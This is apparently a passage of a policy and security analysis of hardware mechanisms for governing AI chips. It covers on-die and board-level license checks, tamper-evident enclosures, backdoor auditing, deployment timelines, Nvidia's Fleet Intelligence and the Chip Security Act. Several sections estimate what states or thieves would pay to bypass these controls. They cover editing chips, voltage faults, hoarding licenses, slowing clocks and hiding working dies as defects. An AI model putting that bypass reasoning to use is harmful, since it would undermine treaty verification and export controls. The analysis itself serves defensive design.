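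Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verification if nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. They would support it with intelligence work, random inspections and incentives for whistleblowers. Ansari adds that inspectors could cut open sample chips to examine their layers, or check a chip register for inconsistencies.

These methods justify moderate confidence that inspectors would notice widespread tampering, but much less confidence about a weakness the state planted at the factory, because the state can exploit it without breaking a seal.

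### A state openly leaving a treaty

A state that has renounced its obligations has no reason to hide its tampering, so evidence of tampering will not stop it. To do that, the hardware must keep blocking unlicensed work or disable itself permanently.

The state's costs also fall once the regulator stops issuing licenses. A locked GPU is then of little use to its owner, so ruining one costs almost nothing while the supply of locked GPUs lasts. With *k* at zero, overriding a single on-die stop signal would cost $6,250 per unlocked chip instead of $13,750. The total for 10,000 chips would be $82.5 million, which many governments could afford.

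Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Suppose that the state has 100 editing machines and each edit takes an hour. At an 80% success rate, it could override one signal on each of 10,000 chips in about five days. Bypassing 1,000 blocks on each chip would take

10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100 = 100,000 hours, or about 11 years,

even if every edit succeeded. Distributed on-die blocks are therefore the best placement for this case, as long as physical editing is really the cheapest way past them.

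Ansari doubts that it is. He thinks Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block is tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against side channels. Side-channel protection matters little for Petrie's main design, because its blocks hold no secrets to reveal. The glitch detectors matter more, because an attacker could use voltage faults to affect many blocks at once and avoid those 11 years of editing.

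A state could also prepare by saving up licenses. If each license permits a fixed number of clock cycles, the owner could leave GPUs idle while collecting new licenses. Six unused 58-day allowances would keep a GPU running for almost a year after the regulator stopped issuing licenses. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports of actual use to reduce this risk. An expiry date would also work if the module had a clock that the owner could not change.

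A board processor in an enclosure can withstand an attack only if the GPU depends on it and the tamper response acts in time. Confidence that either placement would withstand a determined state should be low, though somewhat higher for distributed blocks. The ability to disable chips also creates a risk for states that comply. Petrie and Aarne warn that a government could use a hidden backdoor to shut down a rival's accelerators or to introduce subtle errors into their work, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iranian centrifuges.

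### An outsider stealing model weights

A thief may need to compromise only one device, so the attack is profitable if the weights are worth more than *F* + *c*. If they were worth $500 million, none of the method costs in the illustrative table would deter a buyer. The defense has to rely on stopping the thief from reaching a device and on erasing its secrets in time.

Unlike in the other three cases, the owner here wants the protection to work. The owner can guard the building, restrict access and watch for intruders, although Petrie and Aarne note that the thief might be an employee. They mention both data centers that train models and those that run finished ones as possible targets.

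On-die protection is better against theft of model weights because the GPU can decrypt them without sending a key across the board. A separate processor that holds the decryption key gives a thief another component to attack. Tamper evidence alone comes too late, since a copied model cannot be recovered. Tampering doesn't have to disable the GPU permanently, but the GPU must erase its keys before the thief can read them. The device also has to report the tampering so that nobody puts compromised hardware back into service.

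Confidence can be reasonable while the owner controls the building, but it should be low if a state's specialists can work on a running machine without interruption.

### How much security is enough

These cases help explain a disagreement over the right security standard. Ansari argues for tamper-evident assurance like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He wants cheating to cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and cheating by states to leave evidence that inspectors can find. He thinks states can edit individual chips, but that editing thousands of them would be economically implausible.

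The flexHEG memo instead requires "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without destroying the chip. It argues that punishment after a violation may come too late if the result is an AI catastrophe. Every major power must also be confident that no rival is technically able to break the rules, or each will keep worrying that another might get ahead.

Ansari's claim about thousands of chips seems too strong for a module with a single point of failure. At the illustrative prices, overriding one signal on 10,000 GPUs costs less than $160 million. His claim is more convincing for a design with hundreds or thousands of separate blocks.

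Tamper evidence also depends on how often inspectors visit. Suppose that a state unlocks 10,000 H100s just after an inspection and runs them at 40% of their peak eight-bit speed for 90 days. They would perform

10,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is about six times the training compute above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Inspectors would find evidence of the tampering after the state had trained the model.

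The memo's standard has the opposite problem, because testing can't prove that no bypass exists. The memo also leaves the security of the assembly chain out of scope, although a backdoor added there could provide the bypass that the standard is meant to rule out. The memo expresses hope that local checks could remove the need for chip registers and human inspections. CNAS, by contrast, expects on-chip mechanisms to need ownership tracking and some form of inspection.

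Petrie and Aarne take a position between these two. They want circumvention to cost most actors more than they gain from it in most circumstances, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that still made secret violations more costly. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it. Their general point is stronger, because a treaty can be worthwhile even if it prevents only some violations.

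Petrie and Aarne's distinction between verification and enforcement resolves much of the dispute. Tamper evidence can be enough to verify past behavior if inspectors arrive before a violation does serious harm and other states are prepared to respond. Enforcing a promise about future behavior requires something closer to the memo's standard.

Regulators could also match their trust in a device to the strength of its protection. CNAS proposes basing export licenses for different countries on the chips' security features. It also suggests a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in current AI chips. A large prize that nobody claimed would be some evidence that *F* was high, though a state that found a flaw would probably keep it secret.

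### Combining the die, the board and an enclosure

A combined design can use each component for the work it does best. A small circuit on the GPU die measures use, checks licenses and blocks the GPU. A processor on the board stores records, keeps time and applies the more complicated rules. An enclosure surrounds the die, the processor and the connection between them.

The GPU should run only if it has a valid license and keeps receiving authenticated messages from its paired board processor. If a license alone is enough, an attacker can ignore the board processor, which then provides a record but adds no enforcement.

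Combining the earlier figures for the enclosed board processor and the single on-die signal gives a cost of $7,000 per attempt and a success rate of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, assuming that the two steps are independent. The cost per unlocked chip is then

[7,000 + 30,000 × (1 − 0.72)] ÷ 0.72 ≈ $21,400.

If the attacker must also find a separate method for each layer, *F* is $30 million and the break-even point is about 3,480 chips. This is much higher than 410 for the board processor or 1,231 for the on-die signal, but it would not deter a state that wanted to unlock 100,000 chips. Replacing the single signal with many distributed blocks would add far more to the cost of an attack.

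The board processor mainly contributes memory and a clock. Petrie and Aarne want enough storage for months of logs. The module doesn't have to fully trust the larger storage, because a small secure memory can be used to detect changes in it. The processor can store the remaining license allowance in flash, while the GPU records each activated license in on-die fuses. If someone restored an old copy of the flash, it would then conflict with the fuses.

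The clock, which lets licenses expire on a particular date, needs a battery and so belongs on the board. The owner might try to slow it down, so the flexHEG memo proposes covering the clock with tamper detection.

The die can also help check the board clock. At two billion cycles a second, a GPU completes about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ cycles in a day. If the board clock records one day while the GPU counts twice that many cycles, one of them is wrong. An owner could hide the difference by slowing the GPU by the same factor, but would then get no extra work from it.

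The separate processor is also easier to audit, and inspectors can read its stored logs. The enforcement circuit on the die can be simple enough to work without firmware, which protects the final check from firmware attacks, the cheapest kind. But the manufacturer could fix a mistake in the circuit only by making new chips.

The enclosure protects the connection, the clock and the battery, and can wipe the paired processor's key if someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne also suggest placing the guarantee processor near fragile parts, such as tamper sensors or the GPU's data connections, so that an attacker who gets inside is likely to break something the GPU needs.

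### Flaws that remove several layers at once

Combining the die and board modules multiplies the difficulty of an attack only if they fail independently. A designer might use the same open-source root of trust, such as Caliptra, in both because it is available and outsiders have reviewed it. A flaw in its signature check could then let an attacker compromise both modules.

Suppose that each layer has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers have one is 0.25%. Adding a 5% chance of a flaw in code that they share raises the total to

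0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0025 ≈ 5.2%.

If both layers run the same code, the second adds little protection against firmware flaws, although an attacker without such a flaw would still have to defeat each layer physically. Using different code avoids this problem, but auditors have to review twice as much. The two versions may still contain the same mistake if their developers worked from the same faulty specification.

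A shared power supply creates a similar risk, since one disturbance might affect the processor, the GPU and the tamper sensors together. Separate voltage detectors would help, particularly if the enclosure has its own battery.

Authorization can be the most dangerous component for the layers to share. A stolen license key gets an attacker past the license check, but not past a board processor that also enforces other rules. If one office could issue licenses, approve replacement processors and switch off tamper responses for repairs, then that office, or a thief or corrupt employee with access to its keys, could open every layer without breaking any hardware. Dividing these powers among separate organizations would prevent a single theft from defeating the whole design, but repairs would take longer because technicians would need more than one organization's approval.

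## Manufacture, auditing and time to deployment

A design that combines the die, the board and an enclosure cannot be deployed until all three are ready, and the GPU die will almost certainly take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a governance module to all leading accelerators would take 1 to 4 years. New chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. A firmware update or a retrofitted part could be in use within 2 to 4 years if it is easy to integrate.

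| | On-die module | Firmware update or retrofitted part |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1–4 years | 2–4 years, if integration is easy |
| Displacing older chips | 2.7–3.9 years | Unnecessary for chips that accept the change |
| Total | 3.7–7.9 years | 2–4 years |
| Ready, if work began in December 2026 | 2030 to 2034 | 2028 to 2030 |

Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment at scale by 2027, because companies are building very large data centers between 2025 and 2030 and may use the same hardware for years. By their figures, if work on an on-die module had begun when they published in April 2025, chips containing it would not have displaced older chips until about the start of 2029.

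### What the on-die estimate assumes

Petrie and Aarne call the 1 to 4 years a rough estimate. It starts when the manufacturer begins active work, so it leaves out time spent persuading the manufacturer or passing a law. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but Petrie and Aarne mention sources that put major architectural changes at three years from design to rollout.

Ansari cites the CNAS report's similar estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Onni Aarne co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common.

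The figure for displacing older chips depends on how fast the stock of AI chips grows. If total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, every new chip has a module, and owners keep their old chips, the share of computing power without a module after *t* years is

*g*⁻ᵗ.

Petrie and Aarne used data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, showing that Nvidia's installed computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to the end of 2024. At that rate, older chips would provide 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. This matches the decline of Nvidia's Volta chips, which provided 93% of its installed computing power in the second quarter of 2020, when their successors arrived, 41% five quarters later, and 9% after three years.

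Computing capacity has since grown slightly faster, by a factor of 2.6 in the year before November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That figure comes from data on several vendors' chip sales, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one.

| Annual growth | Years until older chips provide 10% of computing power |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 |
| 2.3-fold | 2.8 |
| 2.6-fold | 2.4 |

With the newer figure of 2.6-fold growth, the total time to deploy an on-die module falls only slightly, from 3.7–7.9 years to about 3.4–7.4 years. A slowdown in chip sales would change the estimate more. Most of the uncertainty is in the design stage.

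A module that narrowly misses one generation of Nvidia chips might have to wait about two years for the next. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia launched the Hopper generation in late 2022 and increased Blackwell production in early to mid-2025. Its next generation, Rubin, was on sale by December 2026. Sales change quickly once a new generation arrives. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Blackwell has largely displaced the H100 and H200, with the B300 alone providing most of the computing power Nvidia sells.

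Even a small share of older chips can be a very large number. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. One percent of that, running at 40% of peak eight-bit speed for 90 days, would perform

200,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations,

about 120 times the EU AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk. Newer chips may make the old ones uncompetitive at the frontier, but a treaty would still have to account for them by other means, such as inspections or a buyback.

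### What the shorter estimate includes

A retrofitted part would take 2 to 4 years, but the resulting system would be less protective. Petrie and Aarne outline a project costing $10 million to $100 million that would develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor for the network card, and software to log and check workloads. Their estimates for the separate tasks add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. The project would not initially aim for an enclosure that disables a GPU after tampering.

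A retrofitted part also can't add circuits to an existing GPU. To make the GPU stop when the part is missing, designers would need new firmware signed by the GPU's manufacturer. Without that firmware, the part could still report on the GPU or, as an interlock, block its network traffic. The shorter schedule is therefore more realistic for verification than for enforcement against an overt adversary.

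The labor of installation would probably not change the schedule. If a technician needed an hour to fit and seal a module in each four-GPU tray, a data center with 100,000 GPUs would need 25,000 hours of work, or about 12 technicians for a year. But if integration proves difficult, Petrie and Aarne expect deployment to wait until accelerator designers include the module themselves, which removes most of the time advantage.

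O'Gara and colleagues conclude from these lead times that technical research can't be purely reactive. Hardware governance also depends on a few companies controlling advanced chip manufacturing, and Ansari thinks this concentration may last only about as long as it would take to develop and deploy the modules.

### Chips diverted before they have a module

Manufacturers print a die's circuits using patterned plates called masks. An on-die module is part of the same pattern as the GPU, so every die printed from those masks contains it. The factory has no separate step for adding the module, so nobody can take the GPUs before they have it.

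The factory may still have to activate the module. If the GPU runs freely until someone sets a fuse or loads a key, a thief could divert it before then. Designers can avoid this by locking the GPU by default, as in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, where every block starts with an allowance of zero. A manufacturer working with the attacker could also print a batch from different masks, but a new mask set for an advanced process costs millions of dollars and involves many employees.

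A GPU gets its board module only after packaging and board assembly, which different companies often handle, so somebody could remove a few GPUs along the way. Comparing the number of GPUs with the number of modules would reveal a simple theft, but a factory could hide working dies by reporting them as defective. If it made a million dies and overstated the defect rate by one percentage point, it could hide 10,000 working dies.

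This difference probably matters less for export control than it first appears. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald, who says that smugglers usually import GPUs legally into a third country and then re-export them. Shipments range from a handful to about 10,000 GPUs. Products sold this way would already have their board modules, so smugglers would have to remove or bypass them.

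Diversion before assembly is a greater concern under a treaty, because a state that makes its own GPUs could set some aside before adding the modules. Retrofitting existing GPUs creates the same problem, because an owner can leave some undeclared.

### Auditing a block inside a proprietary die

An auditor looking for a backdoor has to determine whether the published design is sound, whether the silicon matches it, and whether anything outside the module can read its secrets or bypass its decisions.

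Petrie and Aarne suggest putting an on-die module in a dedicated block with an open-source design. This helps answer the first question and makes the second easier to answer, because auditors know which part of the die to examine and what it should contain. Spreading the module throughout the die makes it harder for outsiders to audit. The last question is harder to answer, because a hidden wire or an undocumented command elsewhere in the GPU could defeat a sound block.

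To compare silicon with a design, inspectors usually remove the chip's layers and image each one, which destroys the chip. Suppose that a manufacturer has altered 1% of its chips and that imaging always reveals the change. Inspectors would have to examine about 300 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Destroying 300 GPUs for inspection would cost $9 million at $30,000 each, while destroying 300 separate modules would cost $30,000 at an assumed $100 each. If a backdoor is in the masks, every die printed from them contains it, so inspectors need only one sample, but the backdoor would be difficult to recognize among an H100's 80 billion transistors.

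### Auditing a separate processor

A separate processor gives auditors much less to examine than a GPU die. An H100 has more than 4,500 times as many transistors as OpenTitan's Earl Grey security chip. If the separate processor is made on an older process, its features are also larger and easier to image.

Petrie and Aarne propose using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) for some or all of the module's logic. An FPGA is a chip with a regular grid of general-purpose circuits, and a configuration file determines what they do. Outsiders can inspect the file, and physical changes should be easier to spot in a uniform grid. Designers can also arrange the same logic differently on different devices. A factory planting a malicious circuit would then not know which part of the grid would later check signatures, making many such attacks impractical.

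An FPGA's configuration file needs protection, because an owner who could replace it could change how the module behaves without altering any circuits. The FPGA therefore needs secure boot, just as a processor with firmware does.

With the three-processor vote described earlier, auditors don't have to trust any single manufacturer. If each processor has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do is

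3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

But the chance that at least one has a backdoor is about 14%. Petrie and Aarne's warning about sabotage applies if the backdoored one can interfere with the GPU without winning a vote. Good voting circuits would prevent this, but auditors would have to trust those circuits too.

Auditors of a separate processor would also have to examine the measuring and enforcement logic on the GPU die. The best compromise is probably to keep that logic very small and its design open.

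### Patches and replacements

Flaws in hard-wired logic last as long as the chip. A manufacturer can correct later chips, but sales of flawed ones continue in the meantime. Suppose a flaw is discovered that affects every chip in use, and a corrected design takes two years. At 2.6-fold annual growth, total computing power would grow by a factor of 2.6² ≈ 6.8 in that time, so 85% of the flawed computing power would have been sold after the discovery. A small change to a chip's wiring layers might take months instead, so much less flawed computing power would be sold.

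Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners have to replace hardware if a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete. If license checkers use a fixed public-key method, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could make that method obsolete on every chip at once.

Firmware can be patched whether the module is on the die or on the board, but attackers may target the update process because it can change the module's rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a module accept an update only if a set number of authorized parties have signed it. The module computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, ignores unknown or repeated signers, and counts the valid signatures. If it required signatures from three of five governments, two could not impose an update on their own, but three could block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. A change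 to a setting within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than a new version of the firmware.

Owners also have to install the updates. If licenses last three months, an owner can ignore an update for that long. Shorter licenses speed up patching but burden operators, especially those who keep their data centers offline. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licenses through a data diode, a link whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction.

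One option is to give owners a fallback set of rules that nobody can revoke, so that a regulator could slow GPUs but never stop them completely. This would limit abuse of the licensing power. But the manufacturer couldn't fix a flaw in the fallback rules without the owners' cooperation, and an owner who benefited from the flaw would have no reason to cooperate.

When firmware can't solve the problem, a board module can also be replaced. If one module serves four GPUs and costs $500 to replace, replacing every module in a data center with 100,000 GPUs would cost $12.5 million, compared with about $3 billion for new GPUs. Easy replacement also helps an attacker, who could install a counterfeit module or reinstall an old one with a known flaw. Component pairing would guard against both, provided that whoever authorizes replacements also revokes the old modules.

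### Who has to agree

An on-die module needs the GPU designer's consent and extensive help, including access to proprietary designs. Other AI chip designers would have to cooperate as well as Nvidia. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which together have the computing power of about 2 million H100s. China also makes its own AI chips, and its government would have to persuade or compel companies such as Huawei to add modules that other countries trusted.

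Outsiders have more freedom with board components, particularly management modules, but data-center operators still have to install them. Changing the network card or memory would require working closely with their manufacturers.

Designers could have commercial reasons to agree. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring might let governments permit sales to more countries. Such monitoring could also help Nvidia enforce its own terms of service, for example against customers who buy cheaper gaming GPUs and connect them for AI training.

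Nvidia has so far publicly opposed modules that could disable its GPUs. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that such controls would give hackers a single point to attack and would damage trust in American technology. It calls a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and prefers software that monitors GPUs with the user's knowledge and consent. Customers' suspicions are a commercial problem for the company. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about possible backdoors.

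NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping its own ability to read them. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. Clipper was a separate chip, so the example is evidence against a separate board processor as well as a module on the GPU die.

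Clipper's cipher was also classified. The flexHEG design differs most from Clipper in its openness, since Petrie and Aarne's module would have a public design and public rules, and outsiders could check sample chips against both. If the module only produced reports, owners could decide whether to share them and whether to install updates, which seems to meet NVIDIA's own standard of knowledge and consent.

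Openness answers the charge of secrecy well, but it doesn't remove the power to disable GPUs. A customer who fully understands a license check can still object to depending on a foreign government for the next license. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several countries would share the authority. Secret updates are another concern, because a signature proves only that an official approved a particular update. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving an official has not approved another one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

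### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's program

The most relevant US legislation is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version by the end of March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November, the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

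Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported from unnamed sources that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3rd, 2026 to include the Act in the final defense bill. The Act was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the bill.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Transformer reported that the bill didn't specify how manufacturers should track their chips, and none of the later press accounts describes a rule on where to place the mechanism. A license check or a tamper-responsive enclosure would go well beyond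 the requirements in those accounts.

One common way to check a GPU's location needs no new hardware. A server at a known location sends a message to the GPU, which replies with a signed proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the GPU is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the GPU seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The check relies on the GPU's on-die key, so an owner who extracted that key could answer from an approved country while the GPU ran elsewhere.

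Nvidia's program, Fleet Intelligence, is also software. Republic World describes an early version that would estimate a GPU's location using its confidential computing features and communication delays, starting with Blackwell. In early November 2026, Nvidia made enrollment compulsory for Southeast Asian cloud companies that want to be official partners, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). On November 30th, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

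World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes Fleet Intelligence as a small program on the customer's servers, with no locator or remote off-switch built into the chip. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each had the computing power of three H100s, they would account for only 1.5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the start date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusing are unknown.

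The program can help an honest company show that it still has its GPUs, and a GPU that stops reporting gives auditors a reason to investigate. But the GPU works without the software, so someone who receives a smuggled one can choose not to install it. Congress may eventually consider stronger measures. According to Asianet Newsable, the House committee's version of the Act would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and diversion.
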